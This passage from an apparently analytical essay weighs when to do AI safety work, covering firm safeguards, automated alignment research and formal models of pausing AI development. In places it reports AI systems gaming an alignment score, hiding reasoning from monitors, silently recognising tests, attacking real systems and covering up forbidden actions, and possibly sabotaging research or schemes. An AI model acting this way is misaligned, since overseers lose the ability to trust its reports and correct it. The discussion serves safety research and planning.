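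The same pattern would appear, however, if current AI were better at drafting a sales letter than at running a warehouse, or if firms lacked people able to install it. In an experiment that was part of the European study, firms that learned how much their competitors had already invested in AI raised their own planned investment by nearly 2 percentage points, so something besides the cost of pulling out had been holding them back. They may have taken the news as a sign that AI works, or feared falling behind.

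To separate these explanations, researchers would need records of individual projects over several years, showing how each firm built its system and when it moved from trial to full use. Tewari asks for such data. A useful test would compare subscriptions with custom systems inside the same firm after news of faster progress. If option value matters, the news should slow the custom projects but not the subscriptions.

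Cancelling an AI subscription does not reverse the staffing changes a firm made while using it. Borri and colleagues find that one standard deviation more exposure to AI agents predicts 2.1 per cent lower growth in a firm's job advertisements over the next six months. After a major release of agent software in September 2025, the fall was clear for non-senior posts but statistically insignificant for senior ones. A firm that stops hiring juniors because agents do their work will have fewer experienced people in five years, whatever the terms of its contract. The ease of cancelling plausibly explains why light use spread so fast, but the case for waiting still holds where AI changes how a firm is staffed or built.

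### The firm's own safeguards

Tewari counts tests and controls among the things a firm can build to outlast an AI model, but does not treat them as a separate purchase. Applying the paper's model to safeguards as a separate purchase therefore extends the paper. These safeguards are monitoring (watching what the AI does), evaluation (testing it before and during use) and access controls (limiting the data and tools it can reach).

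Safeguards tied to one model, such as a monitor tuned to its usual mistakes or a pass mark based on its past scores, have low upgrade capture. Test cases drawn from the firm's own work, with known right answers, keep their value because the firm can run them on each new model the day it arrives. Permissions attached to the data instead of the model also keep their value, as do logs in a format that any supplier's system can produce. Public technical standards would make such logs easier to produce. The firm should build these portable safeguards now and spend as little as it safely can on the model-specific ones, which it should expect to replace.

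Tewari's formula keeps ρ between 0 and 1, so an installed system never performs worse than on its first day. A safeguard can get worse, because a monitor that caught most of one model's errors may miss the different errors of the next model. To fit this case, the formula would have to allow a negative ρ. A firm that relies on an old monitor may therefore be less safe than it appears from its records.

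The cost of delay also changes. A firm that puts off adopting AI loses some earnings, but one that already uses AI and puts off the safeguards runs the risk of harm every day. The loss from that risk enters the calculation in the same place as the loss to rivals, and in the example a tenth of the installation price was enough to reverse the ranking. One leak of customer records could cost more than that. But customers would bear much of the harm, so a firm that counts only its own losses will wait too long.

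Logs are a special case because a firm can't go back and record what a system did last year. They also cost little to keep, and a firm that has them can test a later monitor against real past incidents. If staff use AI through their own subscriptions, the firm may have no logs and may never have considered whether to keep any.

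## Which safety research should be left for more capable AI?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Testing an idea in this field usually takes a lot of programming, and AI makes programming faster every year. Daniel Paleka, who studies the security and reliability of language models, therefore concluded in early 2025 that safety researchers should not start a large project without a clear reason to do it now.

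Paleka applied the wait calculation to research code. AI agents could by then handle coding tasks that took machine-learning researchers up to two hours, but they were improving more slowly at coming up with ideas. He suggested assuming that coding time would halve each year, so the same engineering would take a quarter of the time in two years. Before starting any sizeable technical work, he suggested, researchers should write down its purpose and why it must happen this year.

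Paleka applied this rule to five papers he had co-written in 2024. One described a competition in which teams attacked and defended language models. Most of the work went into building the platform, and the results depended on models that were already out of date, so the same study would have taken less work and been more relevant in 2026. Another proposed ways to check AI forecasters for consistency. It ran to 56 pages, although good AI forecasters did not yet exist, and Paleka thought a quick 15-page version might have been enough. He was content with the timing of the other three: a method for stealing part of a commercial language model, a survey of open problems, and a finding about how models refuse requests, which other researchers soon built on. Paleka concluded that half of the papers were mistimed, though he faulted only two of the five. He also said that the work made him a better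 researcher, a benefit he did not count when judging the papers' timing.

Paleka makes exceptions to his rule. He would go ahead with security research, because it is worth finding vulnerabilities before attackers do. He would also go ahead with work that removes an obstacle for people already working on a problem, and with projects that teach skills AI will not soon make obsolete. The other exceptions are studies of current systems that could influence a technical or policy debate, and demonstrations that draw researchers into a new area. But ideas take time to spread, so he would do these studies and demonstrations only with a realistic plan for reaching the right people.

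### What a two-year wait saves

On Paleka's assumption, a project that consists entirely of coding and takes one researcher 12 months today will take three months if it starts two years from now. Waiting saves nine months of labour, but the result arrives at month 27 instead of month 12.

| Start | Researcher's time | Result ready |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 12 months | Month 12 |
| In one year | 6 months | Month 18 |
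| In two years | 3 months | Month 27 |

A project that takes 12 months if started now might take six if started in a year and three if started in two years, so it would finish at month 12, 18 or 27. The first year of waiting saves six months of work and delays the result by six months. The second year saves only three more months of work and adds nine months of delay. If the result concerns a kind of model that will not exist before month 27, the researcher should wait two years and work on something else in the meantime. If that model will arrive at month 15, the researcher has to start now, even though waiting would save labour.

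Many results have no single deadline and are useful as soon as they exist. For these, waiting a year makes sense only if having the result a month earlier is worth less than a month of the researcher's time. Waiting a second year makes sense only if having it a month earlier is worth less than a third of a month of that time. For an AI system with millions of users, having a better monitor a month earlier is surely worth more than a month of a researcher's time, so work on it should start now. Having a benchmark a month earlier for forecasting systems that barely function is probably worth less.

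If the researcher can change tools midway, starting now takes only about nine months, and a two-year wait saves about six months of labour instead of nine. The saving also shrinks if AI speeds up only the coding. Suppose half of the original 12 months goes on deciding what to measure and interpreting the results. If the researcher keeps the same tools throughout, a project started in two years will still take 7.5 months, so waiting saves 4.5 months of labour and delays the result by 19.5 months.

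Paleka's argument is stronger as advice about the order of work. Suppose the same researcher also has a 12-month conceptual project that AI cannot speed up. The researcher would finish both projects at month 24 by starting with the coding, but at month 18 by starting with the conceptual project, because the coding would then take only six months. The coding result would come six months later, but the conceptual result would come a year earlier. Paleka observes that safety researchers usually have more half-formed ideas than time, so most of them face this kind of choice.

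### Which kinds of work can wait?

The philosopher Toby Ord had proposed general principles for such choices a decade earlier in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), which concerns dangers that threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future. The main reason for delay is what Ord calls nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to predict what form it will take, so early work may address the wrong risk, the wrong part of a risk, or a problem that others would have solved anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early would have less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

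Other work gains from an early start. A change of direction does more good the sooner it happens, as does anything that permanently improves a researcher's skills or an organisation's efficiency. Recruiting can lead to exponential growth if the recruits bring in others. Ord also mentions serial depth, the number of stages that have to follow one another. Builders cannot build the tenth floor before the ninth, so extra workers at the end cannot make up for a late start. Ord was least sure how much this mattered, because the examples in business writing involved a couple of years at most.

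Ord concluded that people should spend the following decade mostly on setting direction, building skills and recruiting, and leave most research on specific risks for later. But that advice assumed plenty of time. Experts surveyed in those years gave median dates of 2040 to 2050 for an even chance of roughly human-level AI. If the value of recruiting effort grows by 20 per cent a year, an hour of it is worth about 95 hours of work after 25 years, but fewer than two after three years. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem now that researchers can experiment on the systems that worry them, or on close predecessors. Ord's principles therefore favour much more direct research today than they did in 2014. If only a few years remain, a research programme whose steps must be done in sequence over two years has to start almost immediately.

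The table applies these principles, together with Paleka's exceptions, to six kinds of safety research.

| Kind of work | Effect of waiting on its cost | Effect of waiting on its value |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation, such as coding and running experiments | Falls fast | Little change until somebody needs the result |
| Conceptual groundwork | Falls slowly | Falls, because other research has to wait for it |
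| Vulnerability discovery | Falls fast | Falls sharply if an attacker finds the flaw first |
| Work that informs policy | Analysis gets cheaper, but persuading people does not | Mostly disappears once the decision is made |
| Training of researchers | Falls slowly | Falls, because less time remains to use the skills |
| Preparation for automated research | Falls somewhat | Falls each time a more capable model arrives first |

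Implementation and vulnerability discovery both quickly take less work as AI improves, but only implementation can usually wait. Paleka thought that with the tools of 2025 he could have done his share of the model-stealing paper, about ten pages of mathematics and algorithm design, in days. The timing was still right, because another group independently found much of the same attack and published it a week later. A delay would have left the discovery to someone else.

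Conceptual work can make later automation possible. Once researchers settle what counts as a good explanation of a model's behaviour, they can have AI look for explanations that meet the definition. But few people can do conceptual work well without running experiments, so some coding has to happen early even though it will soon take less effort. Forecasts of what AI will automate next are also poor, so a laboratory that postponed everything it expected AI to do could lack results it needed.

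### Safety methods that go out of date

Waiting has another advantage for work tied to particular models, because some existing safety knowledge stops working as models become more capable. This transfer loss affected Paleka's competition within months. The larger it is, the less today's research will protect anyone later.

A more serious case is the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent. Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer, which gives developers an easy way to monitor them. But a monitor that reads only this writing will miss more as models learn to solve harder problems without writing anything down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder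 to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Anthropic has reorganised its work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. The team had long aimed to explain fully how models work by breaking them down into understandable components and describing how these interact. On 3 December 2026 it announced that it now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's update gives the loss of visible reasoning as one reason for the change. Another is that investigators need to know why models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

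Researchers have also struggled to give a complete account of a model, but they are having more success translating its internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. The first turns a list of numbers from inside the original model into a written description, and the second tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. The closer the match, the more information the description must have captured. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model took a situation to be a test without saying so. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

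Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems they can tackle directly, using experiments to check whether they are making progress.

An 18-month limit is a sensible response to high transfer loss, since a method that takes three years to develop may be ready only after the models it was designed for have been replaced. But if every team adopted this limit, nobody would do research that takes longer. The slower programme may also have been more promising than it looked. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Early researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of a well-known image model. With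 ordinary design improvements but the same size and training data, Cammarata finds 99 to 100 per cent of them easy to interpret. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and proposes testing it with large numbers of AI agents.

A full explanation of neural networks is therefore a reasonable candidate to leave to more capable AI. It requires an enormous amount of labour, much of it experimental. A monitor, by contrast, is worth building now if it catches something serious this year, even if it will be useless in a year.

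### What AI had contributed by late 2026

By late 2026 AI was already doing alignment research, mainly on problems where a score shows whether a method works. In one experiment, Anthropic used a weak model to teach a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. A score of zero meant the student did no better than its teacher, and a score of one meant the student reached its full ability. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, two human researchers reached 0.23 after a week refining the best existing methods, and a team of Claude agents then reached 0.97 in five more days. The agents' 800 total hours of research cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

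These figures seem to support Paleka's forecast about implementation. But the results vanished in production, according to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. The agents had worked with two small models, and methods that succeed on those may fail on the models a company sells. The agents also found ways to raise their score that the researchers had not foreseen and did not want. Anthropic's researchers concluded that the bottleneck is moving from generating and testing ideas to designing metrics that AI can safely pursue.

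Methods transferred better in an August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), in which AI agents worked on ten known faults, including deception and flattery of the user. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) gives another example, the leaking of private information, which three separate benchmarks measure. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and checked the result on public safety tests. For every fault, the agents found a method that reduced it while largely preserving the model's general ability. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

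Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to devise methods for the same tests. The researchers' methods did worse than the best automated ones, and giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help. The comparison favored the agents, since eight hours is a short time for research and the agents could try many methods and keep the best. Even so, a laboratory that wants to reduce a well-understood fault now has little reason to assign a person to months of trial and error.

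Evidence about AI's share of alignment research as a whole is scarcer. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses a critic of the company who cites a figure of 26 per cent for the share of AI development tasks that Claude "leads". That figure covers AI development in general, where progress is often easier to measure than in safety.

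### Why not leave it all to the end?

If AI can do in days what took researchers months, there is a reason to save most safety work for the last stretch before very powerful AI arrives. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), calls such last-minute work endgame safety. In *"Endgame safety" for AGI*, he accepts that some of it is unavoidable, since nobody can check a system's code before the code exists. But he rejects the conclusion that people should shift resources from today's research to the endgame.

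Byrnes argues that researchers in the endgame will know more but will also be in a hurry, because a less careful developer may go first. Adding ten times as many people does not make most work go ten times as fast. New concepts can take years to work out and more years to win acceptance, and people hired in a sudden expansion need training. Researchers may also find a fault without being able to fix it. A rushed team might try to train a system not to deceive and only teach it to hide its deception better, or might discover that the whole design is wrong when it is too late to start again.

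Some of this applies less to AI than to people. AI agents can be more numerous than human researchers and think faster, so conceptual work that would take people years might take less time. But they cannot easily speed up anything that depends on other people or on physical work. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a safety organisation, gives examples in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*. Improving hardware and physical security can take months or years, as can changing how a company's staff behave. A safety method that needs a large share of the company's computing power also needs management's support, at a time when everyone else wants that power too.

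Hobbhahn distinguishes automating a pipeline from automating research. A pipeline follows a procedure that people have already designed, such as generating tests, attacking a model to find its weaknesses or labelling its internal features. In research automation, AI also comes up with the ideas. Hobbhahn thought current models were good enough for many pipelines but doubted that they could do the research itself. He wants laboratories to build pipelines that can use each new model on the day it appears. In the terms used for firms, such a pipeline has high upgrade capture.

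He recommends this preparation even though he expects later AI to make almost all of it obsolete. It is meant to let each model help secure the next one immediately, and a head start of a few months is enough for that. Developers also need to build their tools in the right order. A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends, so developers need a way to detect such recognition before they can trust their other tests.

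Anthropic has since built a pipeline of the kind Hobbhahn describes. In February 2026 it set a goal of developing an internal method for finding jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's safeguards) that worked at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met the goal with an automated system on 6 October, almost three months early. This still took seven and a half months, so a laboratory that waited until it urgently needed such a system would have gone without one for about that long.

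Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, has roughly estimated how much progress safety researchers could lose by being unprepared. In his optimistic scenario, they have one year with AI that makes them three times as productive and another with AI that makes them ten times as productive. Those two years would contain 13 years of progress at the old pace, a gain of 11. Greenblatt expects to lose about half of that gain because organisations take time to integrate new tools, safety precautions slow the work and safety research is hard to accelerate. That leaves roughly six extra years. On the same figures, preparation that cut the loss from a half to a quarter would add almost three more. These are guesses, but they show how a modest amount of preparation now could save many times the work it takes if the period of fast progress is short.

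### Can people check what AI produces?

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives the most developed case for optimism. It argues that people need only build AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts, and that this AI can then help them work out how to build a safe superintelligence. Building the research AI is no harder than building a safe superintelligence, because anyone who could build a safe superintelligence could also build the research AI. Carlsmith thinks it is probably much easier.

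The difficulty is telling good research from bad. Some research aims to raise a score, and anyone can see whether the score went up. Other research, including much alignment research, resembles ordinary science, in which experiments and proofs settle most questions, and people have a good record of judging it. Conceptual questions have no such test, and progress has been less clear in fields that depend on them, such as philosophy. Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and using huge amounts of it to improve the methods for checking everything else. Companies that want to automate other sciences will face similar evaluation problems, so they will have commercial reasons to help solve them.

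Carlsmith's optimism about automating safety research is conditional. AI that is secretly pursuing its own ends might sabotage the research or hold back its best work. Even if the AI researchers are capable and trustworthy, a laboratory might give them too little time or computing power. So Carlsmith considers restraint in developing more capable AI extremely important even if the automation goes well.

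Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute are more worried. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that automated research could lead people to trust a dangerous model even if the AIs doing the research are not trying to deceive anyone. Before releasing a model, its developers must judge how likely it is to be scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They cannot find out by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, and decide how much it proves. Human judgement on such questions is often wrong in systematic ways, and AI trained on that judgement will inherit the errors.

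Evidence from many tests is also hard to combine, because the tests may share a false assumption. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of scheming before any testing, a safe model passes every test, and a scheming model passes each test half the time. If the model passes ten independent tests, the chance that it is scheming falls to about one in a thousand. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten tests rest on the same false assumption, so that a scheming model would pass them all. The chance that it is scheming is then about 9 per cent, roughly 90 times higher, even though every result was reported accurately. When copies of the same AI write large numbers of papers, those papers are especially likely to share assumptions.

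Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's errors to be harder to find. Training rewards AI for work that looks right to human reviewers, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss. Some will be unlike human errors. For example, an AI agent testing a model for scheming might give a file a name that reveals the test to the model. Later experiments expose mistakes like these in most sciences, but in alignment the first sign of one could be a catastrophe caused by a model that everybody thought was safe.

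The 2026 results support Carlsmith's first step by showing that AI can now do useful experimental work on faults that people know how to measure. Chen and colleagues say they chose such faults partly because they could check fixes with a benchmark instead of relying on fallible human judgment. There is much less evidence for the second step, from measurable problems to ones that people judge badly. A laboratory could train AI on questions with known answers and hope that the skill carries over, but it cannot confirm this without some way to judge the harder work. Methods that break a hard question into easier ones may help, although Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing versions do not properly handle pieces of evidence that share the same errors.

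Researchers can begin studying this problem with current models. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an AI research projects that were finished too recently to be in its training data, so that only the judges know the right answers. They also propose asking one AI to hide errors in a set of papers, then measuring how many a team of reviewers finds with another AI's help. Laboratories need the results before they hand alignment research over to AI, because the results will help them decide which parts are safe to hand over.

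## When would pausing AI development for safety research reduce risk?

A developer can gain time for safety research by pausing work on more capable models. But people keep using existing models during the pause and remain exposed to any danger those models carry. Whether the pause makes people safer depends mainly on how much researchers learn in the extra time. Rivals complicate the decision, so suppose for now that one decision-maker controls all frontier development.

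### State hazard and step hazard

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the decision to pause using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 distinction between state hazard and step hazard. State hazard grows with time spent at a capability level. For example, a model that would escape human control if it got the chance will have more chances in a year than in a month. Step hazard comes with each advance to a higher level, because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave. Gan compares AI development to climbing a mountain, where cold and thin air are a danger every day spent high up, and the danger of a fall depends on the distance climbed.

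A pause suspends step hazard, but state hazard continues. When development resumes, the developer still has to take all the remaining steps. If researchers have learned nothing during the pause and nothing else has changed, the pause has only added months of state hazard. Slower development has the same drawback, since it spreads the same steps over more months.

### What a month of pause is worth

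Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at almost every cognitive task. In the model, catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control. If the hazard adds up to H over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H).

Let A be the hazard still ahead, counting both kinds, if development continues as planned. Let w be the hazard of standing still, which is the monthly state hazard of the current model. Let m be the safety knowledge gained per month, measured by the protection it gives, so that a small m removes roughly that fraction of every later hazard. A month of pause then adds w to the total hazard and removes about mA, so it helps when

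mA > w.

During a longer pause, the current model also becomes safer as researchers learn. A pause of n months changes the total hazard from A to

A·exp(−mn) + (w/m)·(1 − exp(−mn)).

The first term is the hazard left after development resumes, and the second is the exposure during the pause. The total is lower than A whenever mA exceeds w, however long the pause lasts. This assumes that after the pause the developer follows the same path at the same pace as it would have without one.

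In Gan's example, the period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, so A is 1.386. At the start, w is 0.00235 and m is 0.086, so a month of pause lowers the total hazard by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or about 0.117. A 12-month pause adds 0.018 of hazard but cuts the later hazard to 0.493. The total is then 0.511, which is a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe.

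These inputs are judgments about a scenario, not measurements. They come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals published in August 2026, which offered the 18 months, the 75 per cent and the 40 per cent "for the sake of example". The 40 per cent was a guess at the risk under a different policy, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan assumed that a year's pause would lower the risk as much and chose m to produce that figure. Because Gan assumed the fall from 75 to 40 per cent, it isn't evidence that a real pause would nearly halve the risk.

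With the example's values of A and w, an immediate pause reduces risk as long as m is above 0.0017, about a fiftieth of its value in the example. Safety research could therefore be far less productive than Gan assumes and an early pause would still reduce risk. This is because Gan assumes that the model in use at the start is fairly safe. If it were already dangerous, research would have to be much more productive to justify a pause.

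Many people also think 75 per cent is too high. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5 to 10 per cent. Lowering A and w in the same proportion leaves the condition unchanged but makes the pause less valuable. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 10 per cent, the same pause would cut it to a little under 4 per cent.

### Should the pause come early or late?

As capability rises, the current model becomes more dangerous to keep running, so w grows, and A shrinks because less development remains for new knowledge to make safer. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months. A one-month pause reduces risk most at the start, and from month 15.9 onwards it adds more risk than it removes.

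Waiting for stronger models may make safety research more productive. It may also reduce transfer loss, because knowledge gained later has fewer capability advances ahead of it. In Gan's model, knowledge loses value only when capability rises, so it keeps its value during a pause.

Gan compares these effects for a 12-month pause in which the developer moves all the computing power used for capability research to safety research. Knowledge then grows about 2.2 times as fast as usual. The chance of catastrophe without a pause is 75 per cent in every row.

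| Productivity of safety research by the end | Knowledge retained over the whole period | Best month to start | Chance of catastrophe if the pause starts at once | Chance if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 14.8% | 14.8% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 30.6% | 30.6% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30.2% | 27.1% |

If knowledge keeps its value, it is best to start the pause at once, even when productivity triples. The best start moves to month 9.2 of 18 only when productivity triples and half of early knowledge is lost. Even then, starting at once gives up only three percentage points, while pausing too late can make things worse. Month 9.2 is still early in terms of capability, which rises slowly at first and has covered less than a fifth of the distance by then.

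Waiting matters more in a slower scenario. If the period lasts 36 months, losing half of early knowledge is enough to make month 21 the best time to start, though the gain over starting at once is only about one point. If productivity also triples, the best time to start is month 26 and the gain is six points.

The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing down is most valuable late, when going too fast is most dangerous and smarter AI can help with alignment and governance. Gan's results only partly support this. If knowledge lasts, a year of intensive research at the start removes almost 90 per cent of the later hazard, so waiting for research to become more productive would add little. A pause of only a month leaves most of the hazard in place. Gan's formulas imply that, if productivity triples, a pause this short does somewhat more good later, even with no transfer loss. A larger rise in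 productivity would also strengthen the case for waiting.

A pause can help even if researchers learn nothing during it. Computing power keeps growing in the meantime, so the developer afterwards passes through the dangerous levels faster. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points in this way, while one that begins after month 12.8 raises it. But this assumes that a rapid advance is no more dangerous than a slow one over the same distance. Many people who worry about pauses fear that hardware built up during a pause will cause a sudden and riskier jump.

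### The cost of waiting for people alive today

In Gan's basic model, if one month of pause reduces risk, every additional month reduces it further. The model doesn't include the benefits of advanced AI, so it contains no reason to resume development. Gan ends the pause by setting a separate limit on delay.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, includes the benefits of superintelligence in the calculation. He takes a person-affecting standpoint, counting only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves future generations for later work. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and ageing. Bostrom therefore compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. The patient may benefit from waiting for a better surgeon, but could die in the meantime.

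He assumes that people have on average 40 years left to live, and would have 1,400 if mortality stayed at the level of healthy 20-year-olds. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch raises life expectancy unless it has more than about a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone. The threshold is this high because the assumed gain in years is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

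When waiting is possible, the question is how fast the risk falls. Let P be the chance that a launch kills everyone, and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let d₀ be the yearly death rate before a launch, 2.5 per cent, and d₁ the rate after a successful one, about 0.07 per cent. Another year of waiting lowers P by about rP. But the people who die during that year lose their chance of a much longer life. Life expectancy is greatest if the launch takes place when these balance, which happens at

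P = (d₀ − d₁)/(d₀ + r).

This closely resembles Gan's condition. The launch risk corresponds to the hazard still ahead, and ordinary deaths to the hazard of pausing.

Suppose P starts at 50 per cent and safety work reduces it by a tenth each year, which makes r about 0.105. Under the formula, the best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when P reaches 18.6 per cent. The launch would still have nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, but further safety progress would be too slow to make up for the deaths that occur during the wait. The table gives more results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In the last column, people value each later year of life 3 per cent less than the year before.

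| Yearly fall in risk | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% | Wait from 50% with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years | 29.1 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |

The longest waits make sense when safety work moves at a moderate speed. If it is fast, a short wait is enough. If it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to be worthwhile unless the initial risk is very high.

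Discounting usually lengthens the wait because it shrinks the value of the centuries that a successful launch would add. The effect is small when safety progress is fast but can be large when progress is slow. With a 50 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years. Bostrom also considers that life after a launch might be better as well as longer. If it were twice as good, the 11.3-year wait in the table would fall to 6.7 years.

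### Whose interests count, and what else could save lives?

Counting future generations changes the result far more than any of these adjustments. The deaths of people alive today are a terrible loss, but humanity continues after them, while extinction also prevents every later life. The main reason not to delay is then that something else might destroy humanity first. Suppose the chance of that is 0.1 per cent a year and a successful launch would remove it. If we use this figure instead of the death rate, the best time to launch is when P has fallen below 1 per cent. If P starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, that takes about 38 years instead of 9.4.

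In a 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that even very long delays can be right if they reduce the risk of extinction. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of his later paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expected people to quote it in support of speeding up, although it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that the person-affecting standpoint is not his all-things-considered view, but may be part of a more plausible one. He also commented that governments give little weight to people who might live in future millennia, and not much to people now living in other countries. That seems true, but it does not show that governments are right.

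The model is open to question even from its own standpoint. It treats a 10 per cent chance that everybody dies as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person's life expectancy is the same in both cases. Most people also care whether their children, their country and their life's work outlast them. For them, losing everyone at once is worse than the same expected number of separate deaths, so they should accept less risk than the model's calculations imply.

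Medicine may also improve without superintelligence. If other advances doubled remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the wait would grow from 9.4 to 15 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 18.6 to 10 per cent. Bostrom accepts this point and adds that a launch 50 years from now might make sense if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years. He tests how such a drop would change his results but does not estimate how likely it is. That omission is serious because researchers could still use existing AI to develop medicines during a pause in frontier development.

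The size of the gain from superintelligence is equally uncertain. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the 9.4-year wait would roughly double. The model supports an early launch mainly for people who expect superintelligence to give them centuries of healthy life and think little else will do so.

### Hurrying to the point where a pause works best

Bostrom's more detailed model separates the years before the first artificial general intelligence from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to speed up sharply once the system exists, because researchers can study it directly and use it in their work. Progress then slows again because the easiest problems get solved first.

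In Bostrom's main scenarios, risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause, then 25 per cent a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. Nearly half of the risk is gone after those first 1.3 years. If research before the system exists reduces risk by 5 per cent a year, 1.3 years of it removes only about 6 per cent. If the system is ten years away and the risk today is 50 per cent, the best pause in this scenario lasts 1.3 years. Many of the pauses Bostrom recommends end exactly when one of his assumed periods of rapid progress ends. He assumes these periods in order to work out their consequences, and the model provides no evidence that they will happen.

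If the decision-maker can also speed up development, Bostrom's advice becomes "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the same scenario, the best plan is to build the system immediately, if possible, instead of taking ten years, and then pause for 1.3 years before launch. The launch comes ten years sooner, but researchers lose the progress they would have made in that time. On Bostrom's figures, this raises the chance that the launch kills everyone from about 16 to 26 per cent.

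Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give a reason to think that hurrying is even riskier. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of models for safety work before the next one replaces it. By the time AI reaches any given level of capability, they will have learned less than they would have at the slower pace.

They also set out the opposing argument, that safety research depends on frontier progress because researchers need advanced models to study and work with. But even if research is more productive with advanced models, faster progress leaves less time for it at each level of capability. In Gan's scenario, doubling the speed throughout would raise the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 87 per cent, even though people would be exposed to each model for half as long. To offset this, a developer would have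 to use the time it saved for a later pause, as Bostrom proposes, and that pause would have to be safe.

Gan and Bostrom make very different assumptions about how dangerous it is to pause while holding a powerful model. At the end of Gan's period, state hazard is about 0.6 a month, which means a 45 per cent chance of catastrophe within a month if nothing changes. Bostrom counts the danger from the new system mainly at launch. His pessimistic case for the pause doubles the ordinary death rate, which adds only a 2.5 per cent risk of death a year. A late pause is therefore attractive if developers can study a finished system without letting it do harm, and very risky if they cannot. Keeping the system from customers may not be enough to prevent harm, since models have already attacked real computer systems during tests.

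Tests during a pause can show whether to continue it. In one version of Bostrom's model, nobody knows how risky the new system is, and researchers test it each time they have cut its risk by a fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the remaining risk, so the tests readily expose a very dangerous system but barely distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. The best plan is to launch sooner after good results and later after bad ones. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another, testing brings the launch forward by two years at slightly higher risk. Testing leaves people better off on average in all eight scenarios, though sometimes by less than 1 per cent.

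Delaying a launch has option value only if someone acts on what is learned by waiting. Bostrom warns that a pause might never end, because the people in charge at each date may be healthy enough to prefer further delay. This would be another case of Kennedy's incentive trap. A pause could also come too early, achieve little and make people less willing to pause later, when pausing would do more good.

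## Can safety infrastructure and standards be left until they are needed?

A developer can stop a training run in a day, but building a secure data centre or training a team of evaluators can take years, so work on them has to start before the need is certain. Faster AI progress makes this harder, because building permits, security clearances and standards committee votes take about as long as before, while models change more in the meantime.

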